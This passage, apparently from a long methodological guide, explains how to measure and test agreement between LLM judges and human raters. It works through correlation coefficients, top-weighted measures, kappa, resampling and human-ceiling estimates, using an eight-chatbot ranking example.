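For the eight systems, the numerator is 74,838 and the denominator is √(47,903.5 × 155,296), which gives an r of 0.87. The value of r measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human scores.

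The r of 0.87 is much higher than the tau of 0.571, but most of it comes from one system, GPT-4. Both human and model raters put GPT-4 far ahead of the rest, and the product of its deviations from the two mean scores is 61,249, or 82% of the numerator of r. The other seven systems together contribute 18%, partly because Guanaco-7B's product is negative.

Machine translation researchers had the same problem. Their annual competition, the Conference on Machine Translation, used to compare automatic quality scores with human ratings by Spearman's rho. It changed to Pearson's r in 2014 because many translation systems had almost equal scores, and harmless swaps among them lowered rho. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) then showed that one or two systems much worse than the rest can distort r. On English–German, with 22 systems, an automatic score called YiSi-2 had an r of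 0.92 with the human ratings, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. YiSi-2 separated the poor systems from the rest, but its scores for the other 20 were unrelated to the human ratings. An outlier can also hide a relationship. On Gujarati–English, removing a single system changed YiSi-2's r from −0.57 to 0.82.

Rank coefficients discard information that can help to tell two judges apart. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared coefficients on six sets of human ratings, using 32 automatic evaluation methods, 18 of them based on language models. For each pair of methods, they tested whether one correlated better with people than the other, then averaged the p-values. A lower average means the coefficient separates methods more easily. At the system level, the average was 0.136 for Pearson's r, 0.339 for Spearman's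 rho and 0.381 for Kendall's tau. They also split the prompts randomly into halves and compared the rankings of the 32 methods from each half. The average tau between the two rankings was 0.70 when the methods were ranked using Pearson's r and 0.49 when they were ranked using either rank coefficient.

This is a good reason to look at r when choosing between two judges, since rank coefficients are based on very little data when there are only five to sixteen systems, as in those datasets. But it doesn't justify relying on r alone, because r can also be stable when the same extreme system dominates it in both halves of the data.

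### The top of the list

People who use a ranking to choose a chatbot care mostly about the first few places. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the human top k that also appears in the judge's top k. The human raters' top three are GPT-4, Guanaco-65B and Guanaco-7B. When GPT-4 is the judge, its top three are GPT-4, Guanaco-65B and Guanaco-33B, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. A random ranking would have an average overlap of 3/8.

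This measure ignores the order within the top k, so the overlap is perfect even if the judge lists the best three backwards. It also ignores how much worse a wrongly chosen system is. GPT-4 put Guanaco-33B in third place instead of Guanaco-7B, but the human raters had those two one point apart, so by their scores someone who followed GPT-4's top three would lose almost nothing. It helps to report that loss too, which is the human score of the systems people would have chosen minus the human score of the systems the judge chose.

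Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, proposed a measure that covers the whole list but gives more weight to its top. They worked on comparing search engines, and they named it *AP correlation* after average precision, a standard score in that field. It goes down the judge's list from second place. For the system at rank i, C(i) is the number of systems above it that the reference ranking also places above it. Then

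τ_ap = (2/(N − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

with the sum running from i = 2 to N. The system in second place has only one system above it, so one mistake there costs a whole unit of the sum. A mistake involving the system in eighth place costs a seventh.

For GPT-4's ranking, with the human ranking as reference, the terms are:

| Rank i | System at that rank | Systems above it in the correct order | C(i)/(i − 1) |
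|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Guanaco-65B | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Guanaco-33B | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Vicuna-13B | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 6 | Guanaco-13B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Bard | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 8 | Guanaco-7B | 2 of 7 | 0.286 |

They add up to 6.086, so τ_ap is (2/7) × 6.086 − 1, or 0.74. This is higher than tau because the first five systems in GPT-4's ranking are in the human order and the errors all come lower down. If errors were spread evenly across the list, τ_ap and tau would be equal on average.

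Exchanging the roles of the two rankings lowers τ_ap to 0.64. With GPT-4's ranking as the reference, the calculation goes down the human list, where Guanaco-7B is third. Guanaco-33B, Vicuna-13B, Guanaco-13B, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard each have at least one system above them that GPT-4 ranks below them, so the seven terms are 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 4/6 and 6/7. The same six pairs are discordant as before, but the five that involve Guanaco-7B are no longer all counted at last place. They are spread over the fourth to eighth places, and a mistake in any of these except the eighth weighs more than one in last place.

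Yilmaz and colleagues intended the ranking under test to supply the list and the trusted ranking to be the reference, so 0.74 is the right figure here. When neither ranking is the trusted one, as with two judges, they average the two directions, which would give 0.69. But the 0.74 weights errors by their place in the judge's list, so a good system that the judge wrongly put at the bottom lowers it only slightly. Reporting the 0.64 as well would help anyone worried about missing a good small chatbot.

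Tau and AP correlation can differ widely. Yilmaz and colleagues give two rankings of eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. The first, 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, has its mistakes at the top, and the second, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6, has them at the bottom. Both have five discordant pairs and a tau of 0.643, but the AP correlation is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

Real data had the same pattern. At TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations, researchers often treated two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent. In one example from Yilmaz and colleagues, an inexpensive method of judging search results had a tau of 0.954 with the full method, but the system it ranked first was eleventh under the full method. AP correlation was lower, at 0.864. In another example, the overall tau was 0.733, but among the ten best systems alone it was −0.378, meaning their order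 was closer to reversed than to correct.

*Rank-biased overlap* is another top-weighted measure. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) designed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists that are incomplete or share only some members, such as the results of two search engines. Unlike tau and rho, it doesn't need the same systems in both rankings, so it can compare a judge's top ten with a public leaderboard's top ten when each includes systems that the other lacks.

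It takes the overlap at every depth and averages them with declining weights. If A_d is the share of systems that the two top-d lists have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

The sum runs over all depths d from 1 onward, and p, the *persistence*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator picks. The first place alone carries half the weight when p is 0.5 and a tenth when p is 0.9. The result ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

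For the eight chatbots, the overlaps at depths 1 to 8 are 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 1. The usual extrapolation assumes that the overlap at depth 8 continues past the end of both lists. RBO is then 0.92 for p = 0.9 and 0.93 for p = 0.5.

These high values are weak evidence of agreement. With p at 0.9, 43% of the weight falls on depths beyond the eighth, where two complete rankings of the same eight systems always agree. Even a judge that ranked the eight in reverse order would have an RBO of 0.59, compared with 0.04 when p is 0.5. Short lists therefore need a small p, and an RBO value cannot be interpreted without its p. If both rankings contain all the same systems, AP correlation is easier to interpret.

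Ties complicate both measures. Software that breaks ties by name puts the tied systems in the same order in both lists, which makes the lists seem to agree more than they do. Corsi and Urbano showed this for rank-biased overlap and gave versions of it that average over all ways of breaking the ties. Urbano and Marrero (2017) did the same for AP correlation in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, and the R package *ircor*, available on CRAN, calculates those versions along with tau-a and tau-b.

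### How much one system matters

All these numbers depend on which systems are in the table. Leaving out one system at a time shows how strongly.

| System left out | Tau | Rho | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.34 |
| Guanaco-65B | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.87 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.94 |
| Guanaco-33B | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.87 |
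| Guanaco-13B | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.87 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.91 |
| Bard | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.87 |

Without Guanaco-7B, only one of 21 pairs is discordant, and tau rises to 0.905. Removing GPT-4 instead eliminates seven concordant pairs but none of the six discordant ones, and r falls to 0.34. Removing Guanaco-65B has the same effect on tau and rho as removing GPT-4, since both rankings give each of these models the same position, but it leaves r unchanged because Guanaco-65B's scores are close to the average.

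Leaving out GPT-4 can be justified on other grounds, since it was the judge as well as a contestant. An evaluator who wants to know how well GPT-4 judges other chatbots should use the seven remaining systems, which give a tau of 0.429. Guanaco-7B should be kept because it is the system that GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about.

Mathur and colleagues offer a rule that respects this distinction. It looks for outliers in the human scores only, since a system with an odd combination of human and automatic scores may be an error of the automatic method, and evaluators need to see those. For each system with human score s, compute

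z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and set aside any system with a z beyond 2.5 in either direction. The rule uses medians because an outlier would distort the mean and standard deviation. In the 2023 table the median human score is 996.5 and the median distance from it is 24. GPT-4 has a z of 5.0 and goes out. Guanaco-7B has a z of 0.4 and stays. Bard, at −2.46, only just stays, which is a reminder that the cut-off of 2.5 is a convention. Reporting the coefficient with and without the outliers is safer than reporting only one, because a judge that wrongly rates a terrible system highly will look better once that system is gone.

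Correlations calculated over small sets of systems can swing to extremes. Mathur and colleagues calculated r over groups of four translation systems with neighboring ranks. For German–English, the standard automatic score, BLEU, had a correlation of 1 with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth. On the top four, which differ from that group by one system, the correlation was −1.

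The choice of systems can also unintentionally inflate a coefficient. Suppose we add two very weak chatbots to the eight, and both people and GPT-4 rank them ninth and tenth. There are now 45 pairs, still with 6 discordant, so tau rises from 0.571 to 0.733 and rho from 0.619 to 0.806, although GPT-4 is no better as a judge. Benchmarks that cover a wide range of quality therefore tend to have higher coefficients than benchmarks of similar systems.

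The tau of 0.43 and rho of 0.55 in the paper by Dettmers and colleagues are hard to use because the scores for the eight systems give 0.571 and 0.619. Leaving out GPT-4 or Guanaco-65B gives a tau of 0.43, but it also gives a rho of 0.43, and no other single omission produces either published value. A ranking of eight systems with eight discordant pairs and squared rank differences that add up to 38 would give the published values, so the researchers may have used a slightly different version of the scores. The paper has a small inconsistency of that kind, since Guanaco-13B has 916 points under GPT-4 in one table and 913 in another, though its rank is the same in both. The paper doesn't state which data the two coefficients came from.

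Researchers should therefore report a coefficient with its list of systems, who the human raters were, and ideally both sets of scores, so that readers can recalculate it. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. The two groups seem to have valued different things.

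### Correlation is not agreement

Every coefficient so far can equal 1 while the judge's scores are badly wrong. If a judge doubled each system's distance from 1000 on the Elo scale, a human score of 1050 would become 1100 and one of 900 would become 800. The order would be unchanged and the scores would lie on a straight line, so tau, rho and r would all be 1. But a system with a 100-point lead, which people prefer 64% of the time, would be given a 200-point lead and an expected win rate of 76%. A team that used the judge to decide whether an upgrade was worth its price would greatly overestimate how much users preferred the new version.

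The 2023 table has a milder form of this fault. The standard deviation of GPT-4's scores for the eight systems is 1.8 times that of the human scores. For the seven systems other than GPT-4, the ratio is only 1.1, so most of the exaggeration comes from the lead GPT-4 gives itself over the others.

If the goal is to predict win rates, the two sets of scores should be compared by the win rates they imply. The Elo formula converts each pair of scores into an expected win rate, once with the human scores and once with the judge's. The average absolute difference between the two is the judge's typical error, which is about 10 percentage points over the 28 pairs. GPT-4 should beat Guanaco-65B 71% of the time according to the human scores and 87% according to its own verdicts. The largest error is for Guanaco-7B against ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, where Guanaco-7B's expected win rate is 63% from the human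 scores and 38% from GPT-4's. An r of 0.87 does not show how large these errors are.

A judge can also shift every score by the same amount. On the Elo scale this is harmless because only the gaps between scores matter, and in the 2023 table it can't happen because both sets of scores average about 1000. But a judge that marks single answers from 1 to 10 can score every chatbot higher than humans do. In that case, the right measure to add is the *mean difference*, the average of the judge's score minus the human score.

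In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had similar and rather weak correlations with human ratings (r = 0.275 and 0.340). But LLaMA's scores were on average 23.0 points above the human ones, and Qwen's were 9.5 points above. LLaMA's average absolute error was 27.7 points, so most of its error was in one direction. Recalibration could remove that part but would leave the correlation as weak as before.

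Whether a constant shift matters depends on the use. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the panel of model judges scored answers somewhat lower than people did, but this didn't affect the ranking because the same panel scored every system. The shift varied by language. It was zero for languages with few resources and about a third of a point, on a five-point scale, for some of the others. If two systems had answered questions in different mixes of languages, the shift would have favored one of them.

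Shifts in scores matter most when answers need a minimum score to pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports rank correlations for the ordering of systems, and Cohen's kappa for how well the judge and the human examiners agree on whether an answer passes. A judge that is consistently too strict can have a high r and still fail many answers that the examiners would pass.

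Kappa corrects the observed share of agreement, p_o, for the share expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. If a voter and a judge each prefer the first answer half the time, they agree on 50% of questions by chance, and 70% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. If both prefer the first answer 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 70% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, but kappa was between 0.34 and 0.44. Spearman's rho was higher, at 0.50 to 0.62, because the models tended to order the items as people did even when their ratings differed.

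An evaluation should also report kappa when people will act on individual verdicts, for example to filter answers or choose training examples. It should include the kappa between human raters for comparison, since people don't agree perfectly either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first checks a model judge's correlation with the human consensus, then compares the judge's kappa with each human rater to a human-to-human kappa of 0.801. Kappa is less useful for ranking systems, because a low value may reflect noise that averages out over many votes.

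A single average, whether of errors or of agreement, doesn't show where the disagreement lies. A plot of the differences shows this best, and for this judge it is more informative than any coefficient in this section. Each system is a point, with the mean of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the judge's score minus the human score on the vertical axis. A constant shift appears as a band of points above or below zero. Exaggerated gaps appear as an upward slope, because the judge overrates strong systems and underrates weak ones. If the judge underrates one system in particular, its point lies far below the rest. For the eight chatbots, GPT-4 is at +172 on the far right and Guanaco-7B is at −131 on the left. The other six lie between −62 and +50.

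### Which measure for which purpose

| Purpose | Measure to report | Value for the eight chatbots | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole ranking | Kendall's tau, or tau-b with the number of ties | 0.571 | Mean rank shift (1.25 places), and tau without any system that is also the judge (0.429) |
| Picking the best systems | AP correlation with the human ranking as reference | 0.74 | Top-k overlap (2 of 3 for the top three), and the human score lost by following the judge |
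| Predicting win rates | Average error in expected win rate | About 10 percentage points | Pearson's r with and without outliers (0.87 and 0.34), and a plot of the differences |

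## How precise a rank correlation is

In the 2023 table, GPT-4's ranking of eight chatbots has a tau of 0.571 with the human ranking. A different set of prompts, raters or chatbots would have given a different tau, and with only eight chatbots the difference could have been large. Before calling a judge good, or better than another, an evaluator needs to know how much of its tau could be due to chance. They also need to know how high tau could have been, because noise in the votes lowers it even for a judge that makes no mistakes.

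### Few systems, few possible values

With eight systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.071. The change is 0.056 with the nine systems that Han and Kim used, and 0.001 with the 63 in *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares judges by how well they rank systems.

When tau has few possible values, judges of different quality often get the same one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found this at the Conference on Machine Translation, which had replaced Pearson's r with *pairwise accuracy* in 2021. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that an automatic metric puts in the same order as humans do, so it is tau on another scale. In the 2022 English–German contest, 14 translation systems formed 91 pairs, but the 21 automatic metrics had only 11 different accuracies,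 and five metrics tied at a single value.

An exact test gives the probability that a judge ranking at random would reach 0.571 or higher. Eight systems have 40,320 possible orderings, all equally likely for such a judge, and 1,230 of them (3.05%) have six or fewer discordant pairs. A two-sided test also counts equally strong reversed rankings, so its p-value is 0.061, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

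This result depends on a one-point difference in Elo. If the human raters had put Guanaco-7B just behind Guanaco-33B instead of one point ahead, there would be five discordant pairs. Only 628 orderings have five or fewer, so p would be 0.031. With the actual rankings but without GPT-4 as a contestant, p is 0.24.

A judge should be held to a higher standard than a correlation above zero. With 63 systems, a tau of 0.17 already differs significantly from zero, yet a judge with that tau puts 41% of the pairs in the wrong order. The test result therefore depends more on the number of systems than on whether the judge is good enough to use. Researchers still often run the test because, as *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) points out, most statistical packages print the p-value along with the correlation. In *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with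 Human Judgment*, Graham and Baldwin (2014) describe the related mistake of concluding that judge A is significantly better than judge B because A's correlation is significantly above zero and B's is not.

A confidence interval is more useful than a test against zero. The quickest one for tau uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors are roughly symmetrical:

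z = arctanh(τ) ± 1.96 × √0.437 / √(n − 4)

Applying tanh to the two ends gives the interval, which for the eight chatbots runs from 0.00 to 0.86. The best judge in JuStRank has a tau of 0.83 on the 59 systems that also had Arena votes, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.88. The tenth-best judge's tau of 0.78 is inside that interval. All ten values are also slightly too high, because JuStRank lists each judge with the prompt format and aggregation method that worked best for it.

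The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but GPT-4's score in the 2023 table is a clear outlier. It also accounts for chance variation only in the choice of systems, not in the prompts or votes.

### What to resample

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without such a formula. It draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, recalculates the statistic on each, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. An evaluator must decide what to draw, and that choice determines which kind of uncertainty the bootstrap estimates.

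| What the evaluator draws again | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on each comparison | Prompts, answers and systems | Would other raters, reading the same answers, have produced the same agreement? |
| Prompts, with their votes and verdicts | Systems | Would the agreement for these systems hold on other prompts of the same kind? |
| Systems | Prompts | Would the judge agree as well with people about other chatbots? |

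The second question suits a team choosing among a fixed list of chatbots, and the third suits anyone who publishes a judge for others to use on new chatbots. The answer to the third is usually much less certain.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested these choices on automatic scores for summaries. They randomly split the systems and the input documents into two halves, calculated a 95% interval for Pearson's r from one half, and checked whether it contained the r from the other. Over 1,000 repetitions on each of three datasets, the interval contained the other half's r 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only documents, 76% to 81% when they resampled only systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. The choice of systems therefore caused more of the variation than the choice of documents.

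The researchers took 95% coverage as the ideal, but this is too strict. The correlation in the second half is itself a noisy estimate, so a correct 95% interval for the true value would contain the second-half correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, resampling both systems and prompts gives intervals that are about right on one dataset and too wide on the other two. Resampling prompts alone still gives intervals that are too narrow for claims about new systems.

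For chatbots and a judge that compares answers in pairs, the full procedure is:

1. Make one record per comparison, with the prompt, the two systems, all the votes and the judge's verdict.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data. Take every record that belongs to each one, and count a prompt twice if it comes up twice.
3. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes in this sample, and separately to the verdicts.
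4. Draw systems with replacement, as many as there are, and look up their two scores. Skip this step if the claim concerns only these systems.
5. Calculate tau-b between the two sets of scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the taus.

Keeping the prompts fixed in step 2 and drawing from the votes on each comparison measures the uncertainty from the votes alone. This needs several votes per comparison, so it won't work on Arena data with one vote each. Drawing prompts and then drawing votes again within each prompt would count the voters' noise twice.

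The records for one prompt must stay together because they are not independent, since an unusual prompt affects every system that answers it. Narayanan, whose data had 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, resampled whole articles for this reason. Step 5 uses tau-b because drawing systems with replacement produces copies, which tie in both rankings. With eight systems, these ties would lower tau-a by about an eighth on average.

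The resampled taus also tend to be lower than the original, because resampling adds noise to rankings that are already noisy. This is the likely reason if the original value lies near the top of its interval.

The intervals for summaries were wide. On one dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents, the interval for tau was −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a score that counts pairs of adjacent words shared with a human-written summary. ROUGE-2 could therefore put anywhere from about 8% to 55% of the system pairs in the wrong order. On another dataset, with 58 systems and 48 documents, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

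More verdicts are the cheapest way to narrow the interval. In two summarization datasets, people had rated summaries of only 100 of the collection's 11,490 documents. A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), calculated the automatic scores on all the documents and kept the human ratings for the 100. The intervals shrank by 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other. A model judge can likewise give verdicts on extra prompts, as long as they resemble the ones people voted on. This removes noise only from the judge's ranking, not from the human ranking.

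### Comparing two judges

Two judges in the same evaluation usually rank the same systems, and the evaluator compares both rankings with the same human votes. If the votes happen to overrate one chatbot, both correlations fall. Each correlation's confidence interval includes this shared error, so the two intervals can overlap even when one judge is clearly better.

A *paired bootstrap* removes the sampling error that the two judges share. The evaluator follows the steps above, but computes both judges' taus on each sample of prompts and systems and records the difference. If the 95% interval of the differences excludes zero, the judges' taus differ.

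A *permutation test* instead estimates how large a difference in tau would arise if the two judges were interchangeable. For each comparison, the evaluator swaps the two judges' verdicts with probability one half, then refits the scores and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a difference at least as large as the real one. If the judges give numerical scores, the evaluator first has to put those scores on a common scale.

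Deutsch and colleagues (2021) compared these tests on a case where they knew which metric was better. They took ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and made a worse version that used only a random part of each summary. The permutation test that swapped scores summary by summary detected the difference most often. At the system level, the paired bootstrap almost never detected it.

That result favors the permutation test, but the experiment covered only a case with a real difference, so it doesn't show how often the test gives a false positive. When verdicts are swapped one by one across hundreds of prompts, each shuffled judge is an even blend of the two originals. The shuffled judges therefore hardly differ, and even a small real difference looks significant. If that difference comes from two or three particular chatbots, it may vanish with other chatbots. Swapping all of a chatbot's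 scores at once is safer for claims about new chatbots, but eight chatbots allow only 256 such swaps, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004.

For Pearson's r, machine translation researchers long used *Williams' test*, which Graham and Baldwin recommended to them in 2014. It needs only three correlations and the number of systems n. With r₁₃ and r₂₃ for the two judges' correlations with people, and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other,

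t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((r₁₃ + r₂₃)²/4)(1 − r₁₂)³)

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

The evaluator compares t with a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose GPT-4 correlates with the human evaluation at r = 0.87, another judge correlates with it at 0.70, and the two judges correlate with each other at 0.80. With eight systems, t is 1.21, well below the 2.02 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. With 63 systems, the same correlations give a t of 4.17, which is highly significant.

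Williams' test also assumes normally distributed scores, and it loses power when the correlations are low. Deutsch and colleagues showed the loss of power by running the test on 231 pairs of automatic translation metrics. They found 81 significant differences when the metrics' correlations with human judgments averaged 0.9, and three after shifting the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

Such tests showed that many apparent winners were not clear winners. Graham and Baldwin applied Williams' test to a 2012 contest and found that only 34% of the automatic scores significantly outperformed BLEU, the standard score, for a given language pair. In the 2017 Chinese–English contest, nine scores shared first place because no other score significantly beat them.

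Testing many judges can also make some look better than others by chance. Twelve equally good judges form 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs will differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

Thompson and colleagues changed the measure itself. Their *soft pairwise accuracy* replaces the right-or-wrong count for each pair with

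1 − |p_h − p_j|

where p_h is the one-sided p-value for the claim that the first system is better according to people, and p_j is the same according to the judge. Both are near 0 or 1 when the evidence is clear and near 0.5 when it isn't. People hardly separated Guanaco-7B from Guanaco-33B, so p_h for that pair is about 0.5. GPT-4 put them 113 points apart, and if that gap is statistically clear, the pair earns about half a point. It would have earned the same half point if GPT-4 had been equally sure of the opposite order.

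In the translation data, soft accuracy gave almost every automatic score a distinct value and yielded 31% more significant differences between them. The conference adopted it in 2024. It works well for comparing judges on one dataset, but its value depends on the amount of data. If a judge reads ten times as many prompts, its results show small differences with more certainty than the human votes do, which lowers its soft accuracy.

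### The human ceiling

All these methods describe the uncertainty of the coefficient, but they don't show what value a good judge should reach. Take two systems that truly differ in how much people like them. Suppose the ranking from the votes puts them in the right order with probability p, and the judge does so with probability q. If their errors are independent, the two rankings agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

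pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Over many such pairs, this gives

expected τ = 2(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A perfect judge has q = 1, so its expected tau is 2p − 1, which is called the *human ceiling*. If p is 0.76, the ceiling is 0.52, and a judge that orders 90% of these pairs correctly has an expected tau of 0.42.

A p of 0.76 is not unusual, since 50 votes give about that when people truly prefer one system 55% of the time. Most tables also contain easier pairs, which raise the tau a perfect judge would get on average. If 18 of 28 pairs had a p of 1 and the other 10 had a p of 0.76, a perfect judge's expected tau would be (18 + 10 × 0.52)/28, or 0.83.

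The evaluator doesn't know p directly but can estimate the ceiling by splitting the votes at random into two halves, ranking the chatbots from each half, and correlating the two rankings. Averaging the result over many random splits gives a stable estimate.

That figure is not yet the ceiling, for two reasons. Both halves are noisy, while a perfect judge is not, and each half has only half the votes. For Pearson's r there is a standard correction. If the halves correlate at R_half, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of all the votes together, and the ceiling is its square root:

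R = 2R_half / (1 + R_half), ceiling = √R

Halves that correlate at 0.80 give a reliability of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94.

Tau has no equally simple correction, and the uncorrected figure can be far too low. In the example with 50 votes per pair, two halves of 25 votes would have an expected tau of about 0.15, while a perfect judge would reach 0.52 against all 50. A simulation works better. The evaluator treats the fitted Bradley–Terry scores as the truth, generates as many artificial votes as there were real ones, refits the scores, and calculates tau between the refitted and original scores. The average over many runs estimates the ceiling, but it will be slightly too high because noise spreads the fitted scores further apart than the true ones.

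If people and the judge saw the same answers to the same prompts, the split of the votes should divide the raters of each comparison. Prompts that happen to suit one chatbot then move it up in both rankings, so they don't reduce agreement. If the judge saw other prompts, as in JuStRank, a chance advantage from the prompts does reduce agreement, so the split should divide the prompts.

Human rankings can be noisy even with careful raters. In a 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues drew two random sets of 100 documents from human ratings of summaries and ranked the systems on each set. The tau between the two rankings was at most 0.80 to 0.85. A perfect judge would add no noise of its own, so its maximum tau with one of these rankings would be higher, but no more than about 0.9. A judge with a tau of 0.8 on those data would therefore have been within about 0.1 of the maximum.

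### Reliable raters who want different things

Dividing a judge's correlation by the ceiling can give a badly misleading estimate of its true quality. In the study by Narayanan, one judge agreed with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers. For coherence, one of the four qualities that both groups rated, the reliability of the combined ratings was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The ceilings were 0.89 and 0.91, so both groups appeared to be sound references.

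The judge, an open model with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.57 with the experts on coherence and at 0.03 with the crowdworkers. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.64 and 0.03. From the smallest judge in the model family to the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

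Part of the explanation is that which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article being summarized. The crowdworkers agreed with one another about individual summaries, but their ratings would give an almost random ranking of the 16 systems. Evaluators should therefore check that human ratings differ between systems by more than chance before using them as a reference ranking.

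The study covers one dataset, and the two groups worked under different conditions. The experts rated twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, which probably made their scores more alike. It is unclear whether expertise or procedure caused the split. Either way, the ceiling measures how consistently one group of people rates, not whether another group would rate the same way.

### Comparing the judge with one person

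Another approach is to test whether the judge agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three experts had each compared with a correct reference answer. Of the models, 36 had an r of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those also had a kappa with the individual experts within or above the normal human range. GPT-4o passed only the first test, with an r of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73, compared with a kappa of 0.80 between the experts.

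Four open models agreed with the experts unusually well, with kappas of up to 0.81. The paper suggests that these models may find the right score more reliably than individual people do, or may miss subtleties over which people reasonably disagree. The ceiling formula suggests that the result isn't surprising. If each person chooses the better of two answers 90% of the time, two people agree on 82% of the questions, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. A good judge should therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. There is also little evidence that the models' agreement is unusual, since the study estimated the normal human range from only three pairs of experts. If that range is widened from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, all four models fall within it.

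The comparison is less fair when the judge is measured against an average of several raters and the people are measured against one another, because an average has less noise than one rater and is easier to match. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this on three sets of software engineering ratings by leaving out one rater at a time and measuring how well that person matched the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and also accounts for how far apart two ratings are.

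Six people had rated how well 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. A left-out person agreed with the median of the other five at 0.78, while GPT-4 agreed with the median of all six at 0.75. GPT-4 had appeared to do better than a person because the people agreed with one another at only 0.69, but comparing each person with the median of the others is a fairer baseline. On every set of ratings, the best judge from the original study fell below that baseline, though the shortfall on code readability could have been chance. Newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

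Some earlier studies found that model judges beat people on the items people dispute most. He and colleagues found the same pattern on summaries of code, where GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45 and agreement among people was close to zero. They then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater also appeared to beat the others, by 0.39 to 0.48. The advantage came from the selection, because raters are certain to look inconsistent on items chosen for their disagreement.

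The same idea works for rankings as well as single answers. The evaluator splits the votes into halves A and B, makes a ranking from each, and compares B's ranking with both A's and the judge's. Both comparisons face the same noise in B, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate a ceiling. If the judge's tau is higher on average over many random splits, its ranking predicts B's better than A's does. The result holds only for the number of votes in A. A judge that beats a ranking from 500 votes may lose to one from 5,000, since more votes reduce the noise in A but leave the judge's biases unchanged.

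## What a small gap in score or rank means

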